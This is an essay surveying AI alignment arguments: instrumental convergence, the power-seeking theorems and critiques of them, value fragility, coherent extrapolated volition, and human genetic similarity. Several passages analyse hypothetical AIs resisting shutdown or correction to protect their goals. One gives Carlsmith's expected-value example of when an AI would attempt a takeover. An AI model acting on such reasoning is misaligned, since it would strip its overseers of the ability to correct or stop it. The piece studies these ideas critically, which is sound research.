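Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2001, under the heading "Convergent Subgoals". He accepted that many different supergoals would lead an AI to preserve and improve itself. He also thought an AI might turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers for even a tiny benefit to its goal, if nothing else in its goals counted against doing so. He didn't regard this as "a killer problem" for Friendly AI, because an AI that cared about people would not take them apart to help them.

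He also described the limits of the argument more carefully than Omohundro did. An AI with a goal that it can complete permanently has no reason to survive afterwards. An AI that wants to keep something going needs a capable agent with the same goal to exist in future, but that agent could be another one, even one from the star Aldebaran. Omohundro thought that even an AI with many copies would usually want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

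### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro argued from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and his co-authors expressed part of the argument mathematically. They define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent's goal gives each possible outcome a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the best outcome it can reach. The average result is 1/2 if it can reach only one outcome, 2/3 if it can choose between two, and 3/4 if it can choose among three. Now suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. The shutdown outcome is the best of the four for only a quarter of possible goals, so under most goals the agent does better by staying on, even if it has no fear of death.

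The main theorems generalise this result, but they depend on strict conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's best course of action takes full account of how its actions lead from one state to another.
- The agent acts optimally. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends a version of the result to agents that are nearly optimal.
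- The option that gives more power has to include something equivalent to everything the other option offers. In the simple case, staying on offers three outcomes that could each take the place of shutdown.
- "Most goals" means most of the ways of assigning the same set of values to different states. It doesn't mean most of the goals that designers would choose or that training would produce.

The strongest results also require an agent that cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present. Even then, seeking power is not always the better choice. In the paper's counterexample, one action leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is not more likely to be optimal, because seeking power can be a detour. The theorems are therefore good evidence that self-preservation needs no special instinct, but they provide little evidence about how often a real AI would show it.

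### Gallow's criticism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis and used it to argue that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe by default. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires would be randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asks what would follow.

He first separates having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes a lot of time and will probably fail. Similarly, resources might be useful to an AI but not worth pursuing. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources will delay the milk.

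Gallow then allows the AI to have desires about how it achieves things as well as about the outcome, which he says Turner and his co-authors leave out. For example, an AI that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop in order to seize more computers. Once he includes such desires, random desires are equally likely to favour either option in a one-off choice between two. With three options, the AI has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each one, however reckless or harmless it is.

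He still finds that, at least in many simple decisions, the AI is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep its present desires, and to leave itself more choices for later. If someone offers it five prizes one at a time and it can keep only one, it will probably refuse the first, because at least one of the other four is likely to be better.

But keeping more choices open can mean risking death. In another example, the AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an AI with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis has some "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it gives Bostrom's prediction weak support at best.

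Gallow's results depend heavily on what he means by random desires. Under his definition, you can't infer how much the AI likes one possible world from how much it likes another. But you can if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It prefers eleven to ten and a million to either, and more resources will usually help it. People tend to give machines goals of this kind, such as winning games or making money. Gallow has a good case against the claim that almost any goal leads to self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, but a much weaker one against Omohundro's conclusion about the chess robot.

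Other philosophers have criticised particular steps in the argument. Nate Sharadin argues, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts supports his conclusion. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because giving up a goal is not a failure to pursue it. They may be right about rationality, but Yudkowsky's AI would still protect its present goals, because it uses them to compare possible futures.

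### What instrumental convergence leaves of the 2001 argument

Omohundro's argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would have no instinct for self-preservation, but an AI may still protect itself without one. This matters less if the AI's goals are good. A Friendly AI would accept shutdown whenever it thought that shutdown was better for people. An AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist, because its makers might correct those goals. Designers would then still face an opponent, even though the AI felt no resentment and had no special concern for itself.

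Such an AI would protect itself only for as long as its goal required this, so designers might be able to limit the problem by giving it a task that ends. This wouldn't help if the AI could always serve its goal a little better by continuing to run.

An AI might deliberately acquire a human-like motive. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an AI in conflict with others could benefit from adding a real desire for retribution to its goals and letting them see the change. An enemy might ignore the threat of retaliation if it knew that the AI would retaliate only when doing so benefited it, but would have to take the threat seriously if the AI wanted revenge regardless of the consequences.

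Deterrence is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would never install a retaliation instinct. He counted the instinct's insensitivity to circumstances only as a disadvantage, but that insensitivity is what makes it useful as a deterrent. An AI would have reason to install the instinct only if rivals could inspect its goals and would change their behaviour as a result, and if it thought the deterrence worth the risk of carrying out a pointless revenge. Omohundro regarded this as an exception to the general rule that AIs preserve their goals. Even so, an AI could come to want revenge for its own sake this way, without any ancestors who had benefited from it.

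## How the argument came to support value fragility

In 2001 Yudkowsky used evolutionary psychology mainly to counter the fear that a powerful AI would be selfish and resentful. He argued that it would be neither unless someone made it so. By 2009 he was using the same biology to counter the hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to care about something worthwhile. His reasoning had covered both cases from the start, because on his account natural selection built human sympathy as well as human spite, and an AI would lack both without deliberate design.

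### What Yudkowsky believed before 2001

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky saw little need to give an AI good goals. He thought that some things were probably right in themselves, and that a mind much smarter than a human would discover what they were and do them. *Frequently Asked Questions about the Meaning of Life*, which he put online in 1999, uses this idea to argue that people should build a superintelligence. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility gives nobody a reason to do anything. If life does have a meaning, humans have not found it, but a superintelligence could.

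Suppose, for illustration, that there is only a 1 percent chance that anything matters. If something does, building the AI is worth 100 and carrying on as usual is worth 10. If nothing does, both are worth 0. On average, building is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0.1, and building would be worth ten times as much at any probability above zero. The weak point is the value of 100, which depends on the assumption that an AI that finds out what matters will also want to do it.

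People who become convinced that something is right usually feel some pull towards doing it. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind would feel that pull, which by his later standards was anthropomorphism. He described this mistake in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, including *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He recalls there that he first took up Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case there was no objective morality for an AI to discover. The plan had seemed unnecessary because he believed an AI would discover such a morality and follow it, but working on the plan in detail gradually led him to give up that belief.

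Yudkowsky traced part of the belief's appeal to the science fiction he had read as a boy, in which villains enslave aliens for looking different and heroes accept minds of every kind. "I once believed them," he wrote of those books in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*.

Yudkowsky keeps some of the old hope in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he says that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. But it would get there from a human starting point. He imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so an AI that shares that wish can settle the dispute by finding out which side causes fewer crashes. An AI that didn't care about accidents could collect the same figures and have no reason to prefer either side. In this example, intelligence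 can correct the beliefs that connect a value to an action, but it doesn't supply the value.

### Selfish like a bacterium

The earliest sign of the fragility argument is Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that a purely selfish AI would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, without the other instincts that restrain a selfish person. He added that such an AI would lack a human's appreciation of absurdity, and he doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists understood human selfishness well enough to copy it.

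The familiar form of a human motive depends on the other motives around it, so someone who copies one motive and leaves out the rest gets something much more extreme. Yudkowsky was discussing a vice and advised against building it in. The same reasoning applies to virtues, although he didn't stress this at the time. An AI that wanted to relieve suffering but had no respect for what people choose might sedate everyone.

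Yudkowsky came close to saying so in 2001, when he discussed an old worry about badly worded orders. A sceptic imagines an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky found this story rather encouraging because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, knows that the AI has behaved badly, so people must have complex machinery for making such judgements. If designers could get an AI to understand that machinery fully, they might not need to compromise on anything. He later used such stories to show how much a designer could leave out.

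### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky generalized the argument in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, written in 2006 and published in 2008. He asks readers to picture a map of every possible design for a mind. All humans fit inside a tiny circle on this map because they share one design. "AI" covers almost everything else, so two AIs may have less in common with each other than either has with a person. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what AIs in general will want.

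*The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a short essay from 2008, adds to the argument by counting possible minds. About 2 to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits, so a claim that all of them have some property has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has it has that many chances to be true. This counts against "all AIs will turn on us" as much as "all AIs will be wise". In a 2006 talk, Yudkowsky had already listed friendship and laughter, along with lust, as things that need machinery, and said that selection had built that machinery only into humans.

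The number of possible designs rules out confident claims about all minds, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular project will produce, because engineers don't pick designs at random. The philosopher Colin Allen makes a similar point in a commentary on Yudkowsky's 2012 book chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the earlier chapter. Allen agrees that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, but he points out that both modify what they have inherited. An engineer starts by choosing a platform, and Allen thinks the dangers might differ a good deal depending on whether superhuman AI grows out of self-driving cars or military robots.

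Allen's point bears on fragility, though he was not discussing it. If a project starts from something that already contains a lot of human material, the range of other possible minds matters less. Yudkowsky would agree that designers have to choose, and in the 2008 chapter he describes their task as picking one design whose good effects they can justify. He and Allen differ over how much the starting point helps.

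### Many desires in place of one aim

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) shifted the focus from the variety of minds to the contents of the human mind. The title comes from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a dying god leaves fragments of itself in a man's head. Yudkowsky's "god" is natural selection, which favours genes only because they leave more copies of themselves. People don't aim to spread their genes, and nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of genetic fitness. As adaptation-executers, people want sugar, sex, children, status, music and knowledge, each for its own sake.

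Yudkowsky was glad that people want many things rather than only to spread their genes. A species with that single aim would fill the galaxy with efficient replicators, and he saw nothing to admire in that. But having many aims makes the AI designer's job harder. On the godshatter account, people have no one basic aim that a designer might state in a line of code, leaving a clever machine to work out the rest. The machine also couldn't recover the list of human aims by working out what evolution was "for", since that would lead it back to replicators.

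### Boredom

*Value is Fragile* brought these ideas together in the thesis that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in detail. That system must also inherit what Yudkowsky calls "metamorals", roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals. He was happy for the future to be strange but feared a dull one. His picture of a good outcome was a galaxy full of beings with pleasures he could never understand.

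Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost every human value except a dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. That experience might be wonderful once, and it might contain nearly everything people care about.

Yudkowsky explains the repetition by a trade-off that AI researchers call exploration and exploitation. An agent that doesn't know how good its options are should try some of them and then stick with the best. Suppose that each possible experience is worth something between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the agent has 1,000 turns. If it tries *k* experiences, the best will be worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. An agent that has to choose *k* in advance does best by trying 44 experiences and repeating the best one for the other 956 turns. With a million turns, it should try about 1,400 and spend more than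 99.8 percent of its time on one experience. The longer the future, the smaller the share spent on anything new. Human boredom, by contrast, makes the hundredth repetition worth less than the first, however good the experience is.

Some readers thought boredom was so useful that any successful mind would have it. In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one objected that an agent expanding through the galaxy would keep meeting new problems, so it would have to keep exploring for practical reasons. He added that his own boredom was purely practical, as far as he could manage it, and that his future was not worthless.

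The objection is partly right, because an agent with difficult goals may do varied and ingenious work for a very long time. But the variety comes from the obstacles and ends once the agent has overcome them. Even a very inventive agent might also produce nothing except paperclips. Someone who values ingenuity for its own sake may still find such a future worthwhile, so the dispute is about values as well as biology and engineering.

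*Value is Fragile* gives two more examples of what could be left out. One mind wants the feelings of making a discovery, finding a perfect lover and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of these has happened. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this is possible.) In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities he would least like to lose. If an alien species had evolved only these three, he says, we might want to be friends with it. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss would be enough to ruin everything, but not that every value is this important.

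The 2011 paper, which also appeared under the title "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI", was for researchers who thought that one well-chosen value would be enough. A phrase such as "a positive outcome" is short in English only because the listener's brain fills in the rest. Yudkowsky had often criticised a proposal of this kind by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 that an AI could learn to recognise human happiness, for example from smiles, and then try to produce more of it. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might cover the solar system with microscopic smiling faces. He compared this failure to a famous and possibly invented story about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to recognise the weather instead.

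Hibbard answered that the comparison didn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, according to the notes to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. In 2004 he had also replaced his proposal with a two-layer one. People's expressions of agreement would train the AI to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then train its actions. This lets people correct the AI when it mistakes a drawing for a face, but the AI still pursues whatever its recogniser counts as happiness, including in situations where nobody has yet corrected it.

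### The inference in four premises

Yudkowsky said that a full defence of *Value is Fragile* would draw on three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he didn't attempt one there. The core of it has roughly this form:

1. Human values are many, and do not reduce to one thing such as pleasure or survival.
2. People have these values because of a particular evolutionary history that could have gone otherwise.
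3. A mind without that history will lack them unless something else supplies them.
4. If a powerful mind steers the future by values with one important part missing, the future will lose nearly all its worth.

Evolutionary psychology supports the claim that humans have many values. If selection added a separate mechanism for each useful behaviour, we would expect humans to have many drives. The support is incomplete, because a drive isn't the same as a value. Many people feel hatred for outsiders and would be glad to be rid of it, so the things they would want in a good future may be fewer than their drives, or at least different.

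The claim about history is more plausible for some values than for others. In discussion with readers, Yudkowsky guessed that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain. He thought it moderately likely to have a human sort of boredom and unlikely to have a sense of humour. For an AI that had started as a self-improving program, he gave pleasure and pain only a moderate chance, and human-like boredom and humour a low one. These guesses follow from the theory, under which a value that solves a problem all animals face should evolve more often than one that depends on the details of primate social life.

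People use the values evolution gave them to judge which values are right, so it is not a suspicious coincidence that their own seem right to them. A species with different values would presumably judge its own to be right too. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought that being "only" human was no reason for people to care less about what they valued.

The claim that a mind without this history would lack human values applies the argument about retaliation to kindness and curiosity. It has the same strengths and the same gap, which is that something other than evolution might give a mind these traits.

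Evolutionary psychology does not support the last premise, because studying how human motives arose can't show what happens when a mind missing one of them gets control of a galaxy. If anything, ordinary experience suggests the opposite. Some people take no pleasure in music and some are never bored, and their lives are not worthless. But they live among other people and have little power to rearrange the world. Supporting the last premise requires an argument about what powerful optimisation does to whatever a goal leaves out.

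### What optimisation does to a missing value

The usual argument starts from the premise that matter, energy and time used for one purpose can't be used for another. An AI that cares about some things and not others will therefore move resources away from whatever it doesn't care about, even when the gain is tiny. The amount it can move grows with its power, from a little for a weak AI to nearly everything for a very powerful one.

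Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between friendship and discovery, and people need both. Let the worth of the result, to people, be the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 50, which is the most they can get. The result then depends on the AI's goal:

| The AI's goal | Friendship | Discovery | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the two, with equal weight | 50 | 50 | 50 |
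| Multiplies the two, with 10% of the weight on friendship | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| Multiplies the two, with 1% of the weight on friendship | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| Ignores friendship | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Adds the two, with 49% of the weight on friendship | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If an AI's goal leaves out friendship, all the value is lost, as Yudkowsky feared. Getting friendship's weight badly wrong does much less damage, provided the AI's goal treats friendship and the other good as both necessary to people. But if the AI treats the two as interchangeable, it puts everything into whichever scores slightly higher, so even with almost perfect weights it can do as badly as an AI that ignores friendship. The damage therefore depends on the form of the goal and how hard the AI optimizes for it, as well as on the size of the error.

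The result also depends on how people's values combine. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future might be, considers value as the product of several factors. If a future gets each of ten factors 90 percent right, the product is only 35 percent, and if any factor is zero, the product is zero. If value were instead the average of the ten factors, that future would score 90 percent, and so would one that lacked one factor but got the other nine completely right. Consciousness seems to act as a multiplier, since most of what people value requires someone to experience it, while humour seems closer to something added. Yudkowsky's three favourite examples are all multipliers, so they show that value can be fragile in some respects, but not that it is fragile in all of them.

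### Doubts about the cost of small errors

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, has asked for years how small an error in an AI's values has to be before it stops mattering. She discusses the question in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. One of her comparisons is with human faces. A face is complicated, and a description that left out the nose would produce something horrible. Yet image-generating programs learned to make convincing faces from examples, without anyone writing down what a face is. Perhaps an AI could learn values the same way and get them right enough.

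Her critics reply that people don't know what "close" means here. Two goals that look almost the same to a human may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and two that look very different may be close. The faces in her comparison are also typical ones. A program that generates ordinary faces stays near its examples, but one that searches for the highest-scoring face may move far from them. Grace's comparison is good evidence that learning can capture an intricate pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern will hold when a program searches hard for extremes.

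Grace also questions the assumption that people get only one chance to get AI's values right. If AI takes over the world abruptly, an error in its values is permanent. If AI gradually becomes a larger part of how the world works, and people can still modify or replace it, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than AI gains influence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has similar doubts, and he separates several claims that people often conflate. He thinks fragility needs fairly extreme optimisation. An AI that tries to be helpful and honest but has a slightly odd idea of helpfulness will probably behave much like one with the right idea, until it takes its own idea to an extreme. Some goals don't require extreme optimisation. An AI that wants at least one paperclip makes one and has no use for the galaxy, unlike an AI that wants as many as possible. Carlsmith also thinks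 a modest amount of niceness, meaning some real concern for what others want, could keep a future good for people even if the AI's other values were strange.

He points out that fragility isn't needed to explain why an AI might seize power. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and leaving humans in charge is worth 99, because its values are nearly theirs. If the AI is certain to succeed, it still gains by taking over. With a 5 percent chance of failure, a takeover is worth 95 on average, so it prefers to leave humans in charge. Now suppose fragility holds in both directions, and a world run by humans is worth only 1 to the AI. Then it should attempt a takeover even at quite poor odds. On this account, fragility matters most when an AI is strong enough to attempt a takeover but can't be sure of succeeding.

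Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value available, but denies that such a future is therefore unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight. Very few genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved. A small target is a reason for pessimism only if nobody is aiming at it or the aim is poor. Yudkowsky thought the aim was poor, but his reasons concern the state of AI research and don't follow from the size of the target.

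### Knowing human values and caring about them

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett used large language models as new evidence in the dispute. He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should consider the problem easier than they once had. He cited GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said.

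Barnett distinguishes an AI that understands human values, but might not reveal what it knows, from one that people can consult about them. The second kind gives its makers a usable function that takes a description of an outcome and reports how good it is. He claims that MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to get. His evidence includes *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which Yudkowsky imagines asking a machine to get your mother out of a burning building. If you ask only for her to be further from the building's centre, the machine may throw her out. You also want her alive and unburned, and a full account of what you want would involve a great many more judgements. Barnett says that GPT-4 makes these judgements about as well as an ordinary person.

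The godshatter account itself suggests that such a function need not be enormous. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with values. Whatever genes contribute to human values must fit in that space, and large language models take up far more.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He had not believed at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. The hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, not just its picture of the world. People, for example, have learned that natural selection favored the desire for sex because it led to reproduction, but this knowledge has not made them disapprove of contraceptives. On his account, complexity matters because a complex thing is harder to get into the preferences intact.

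In the discussion under Barnett's post, one summary of his side was that a programmer can now specify human values in one line of code, by telling the AI to ask GPT-4 what is good. A sceptic answered that it takes just as little code to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, while a language model could follow the AI's whole train of thought.

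Barnett agrees that none of this shows that GPT-4 cares about human values. But he has weakened one part of the case for fragility. *Value is Fragile* imagines designers who leave out boredom, and a system trained on a vast amount of human writing is unlikely to lack the information that people get bored. It is less clear that its judgements would stay accurate under strong optimisation. A model may rate ordinary outcomes accurately and still give a very high score to some bizarre one, and a powerful AI that searched for the highest score would probably find it.

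Yudkowsky regarded the central place of language models in modern AI as a small piece of good news, and the opacity of modern AI as a large piece of bad news. He didn't want an AI to run the galaxy on a language model's idea of morality. He would rather have given it goals such as having little impact on the world, which he thought it wouldn't learn from human writing because people don't have such goals.

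### The 2025 restatement

By this time Yudkowsky was asking for much less than he had in 2009. He thought no one knew how to build a powerful AI that met even the lower standard of not killing literally everyone. In an earlier essay that Barnett quotes, he says that the difficulty of alignment doesn't come from the need to match human values exactly.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with MIRI's president Nate Soares, argues on that basis. The designers imagined in 2001 would have known roughly what they had put into their machine, but companies now train AI systems without understanding what forms inside them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, though critics dispute the comparison. Selection for fitness gave people a taste for sweetness that sucralose satisfies, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce motives just as loosely related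 to what the trainers wanted. They see more danger in these unchosen preferences than in designers forgetting to include a particular value.

The older argument reappears in the book's fable about intelligent birds that care deeply about having the correct number of stones in their nests. The birds find it hard to believe that a clever species could be indifferent to the number. The book then argues that an AI with its own odd preferences would not keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, because in each case something else would suit it better. This repeats the argument from resources, which requires only that people's survival is not what the AI wants most and that the AI is strong enough to ignore them.

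MacAskill objected in a review that the book conflates imperfect alignment with catastrophic misalignment. An AI might not want exactly what its trainers intended and still have no wish to take over, for instance because it dislikes risk and would rather make a deal. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that its conclusion depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that the book does little to justify. If AI improved more slowly, people could learn from systems too weak to do lasting harm.

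Both objections concern the claim about optimisation and power, to which evolutionary psychology contributes the least. MacAskill's objection is harder to answer in general terms, because the answer depends on which preferences training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to expect some preferences that nobody intended, but weaker reason to expect that almost all of these would lead an AI to use up everything people need to live.

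## How alike people are, and whether one AI could serve them all

A designer who knew how to give an AI human values would still have to decide whose values to use. People disagree about religion, freedom and what they owe to strangers, and a powerful AI that took one side could impose it on everyone else. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this choice by drawing on the same biology he used to argue that AIs would be alien. If all people share the machinery that produces their moral judgements, an AI might aim at something they have in common.

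The hope that one AI could serve everyone requires a stronger biological claim than the warning about human-like motives, which doesn't depend on how alike people are. An AI can have a common target only if people are alike in the respects that matter to their values.

### The layer that everyone shares

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes each person as having three layers. The bottom layer, which he calls "panhuman", consists of the complex adaptations that at least 99 percent of people have. The middle layer consists of quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as ability levels and the strength of an emotion. The top layer is personality, which includes a person's beliefs and the ideas they have picked up. He wanted the AI's morality to rest on the lower two layers and use nothing from the programmer's personality, so that it would not matter who the programmer was.

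Each person's selfish motives centre on a different self, so he thought they would mostly cancel out if the AI combined everyone's wishes. A wish for people to be treated fairly has the same content whoever holds it, so it would add up. He compared this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser. For example, if six billion people each pull with one unit of force, the total is six billion units when they all pull in the same direction, but typically only about 77,000 when each pulls in a random direction.

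Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect moral beliefs to rest on shared mental machinery. If someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as other people's, almost anyone will ask why. "Because I'd like it" won't satisfy them, so the proposer will have to claim that such people have done something to deserve it. He thought people demand such reasons because they expect everything to have a cause, and because their ancestors had to persuade others and resist being persuaded. Speakers can't win over strangers by appealing to their own interests, so they look for grounds that the strangers also accept.

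An AI that kept asking people "why?" should therefore arrive at principles more widely shared than the opinions it started from. Yudkowsky predicted that if two people each taught an AI this way, the AIs' philosophies would end up more alike than their teachers'. This is plausible for principles as general as "treat people equally". But people who accept that principle can still disagree about whether it covers animals or the unborn, and asking for further reasons may not settle it.

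His example of fairness has a similar limit. If one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, giving the first child three quarters isn't a fair compromise, because the even split was already fair. If 95 percent of humanity agrees that an even split is fair, he wrote, the other 5 percent don't affect the result, even if each of them thinks it fairer to get the entire solar system. These dissenters are easy to outvote because each wants something different. Their wishes would not cancel out if a minority all wanted the same religious law, or if a majority wanted to exploit a minority.

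Yudkowsky set two requirements, both more realistic than expecting people to share a complete morality. The AI's values had to be at least as clear as existing human intuitions, and he guessed that 95 percent of people would object to an AI that exterminated humanity to solve a mathematical problem. Whatever remained undecided also had to matter far less to any individual than the benefits everyone would share.

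### Asking what people would want

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

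The AI would extrapolate each person's volition by asking what they would want if several things were different:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, and so noticed a better plan that they would otherwise have found only after another week.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred while sincerely believing that hatred is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
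- They had "grown up farther together", since people's values develop through contact with others and not alone in a padded cell.

He preferred this to a list of moral principles, which would leave out most of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. An AI that extrapolates from human minds can draw on all of them, including those nobody has thought to write down.

Yudkowsky explained why the AI should consult everyone by imagining members of al-Qaeda who were building a superintelligent AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They would give him the same advice, since they could hardly expect him to include only Muslims. This is a good argument for a fair procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure will find much agreement.

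### What happens when wishes conflict

The proposal considers how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. For example, if each person's preference were multiplied by its strength, 60 people with a preference of strength 1 would lose to 10 people with a preference of strength 8, by 60 to 80.

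The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. He wanted the AI to leave options open where he could not predict what humanity would decide. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely".

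These rules make disagreement less dangerous by having the AI do less. But Yudkowsky changed his mind about them in 2004, two days after writing the essay. He feared that an AI that began with a rule requiring compromise might never be able to replace that rule with a better one. He decided that the extrapolation should be only a starting point, used to find out what kind of system humanity wanted instead.

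Yudkowsky also acknowledged a worse kind of conflict, in which 80 percent of people, even after extrapolation, care about nobody but themselves. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the voters themselves. They might also vote to exclude the kinder 20 percent from future decisions. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but declined to prevent it by writing a list of rights into the AI. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

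He also would not begin by giving each person a separate AI-granted wish. Such a system might take an infant's present desires literally and never let the child grow into an ordinary adult. It would also set rules for who counts as an individual that humanity as a whole could not revise. A collective system could later give individuals more control, but he thought that an individual system could not become collective.

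His main protection was an off switch. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try another starting point, such as an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, but he thought the limit should be about three attempts, because more would let them keep trying until they got an outcome that suited them. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives one person's judgement great weight when humanity's values have failed to agree.

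LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems the possibility that human values don't converge. Yudkowsky pointed out that extrapolating people's wish to become better can make their choices less predictable, because they may be unsure what kind of person to become. He suspected that this wish was culturally universal, but called his grounds "worthless reasoning". Whether the AI would find much to do therefore depends on how alike people are.

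### Supergenes and personality types

Sexual recombination breaks up sets of genes that only some members of a species have, so it should prevent two complex designs from coexisting in one species. The ruff, a wading bird, is a partial exception. Most male ruffs defend small territories where they display to females. "Satellite" males have paler feathers and display alongside the territorial males without defending territory, and a few "faeder" males look like females and mate by stealth.

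Küpper and colleagues (2016), in *A Supergene Determines Highly Divergent Male Reproductive Morphs in the Ruff*, traced these differences to a stretch of chromosome with about 125 predicted genes. In satellites and faeders, this stretch is reversed. A reversed stretch can't easily exchange genes with an ordinary one, so its genes pass from parent to offspring as a block. A male that inherits one reversed copy gets a coordinated body type, hormone profile and way of courting. A bird with two reversed copies dies, because the reversal breaks an essential gene.

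If a whole mating strategy counts as a complex adaptation, the ruff is a counterexample to the claim in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal" in a sexual species. It is less of a problem for Tooby and Cosmides, who were writing about humans when they said nobody had observed large blocks of linked genes. Male ruffs also share most of their design, since they all have the same basic brain and organs, and the supergene alters how they use them.

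Humans have reversed stretches of chromosome too. Okbay and colleagues (2016) linked two common ones to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. But each made only a very small difference, and neither produces a distinct type of person comparable to the satellite or the faeder, so the human evidence still favours Tooby and Cosmides.

Selection might also preserve many small differences without a supergene, if each temperament does better when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides mention W. D. Hamilton's suggestion that the many niches in human social life might have this effect.

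Verweij and colleagues (2012) tested explanations of this kind using genetic data from more than 8,000 people. Common genetic variants accounted for only about 7 percent of the differences in personality on average. If selection had maintained alternative variants because each did well when rare, common variants should explain more. The result fits better with many rare, slightly harmful mutations, though it doesn't rule out the other process for particular traits. Either way, people would differ in temperament for genetic reasons.

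### Selection since the beginning of farming

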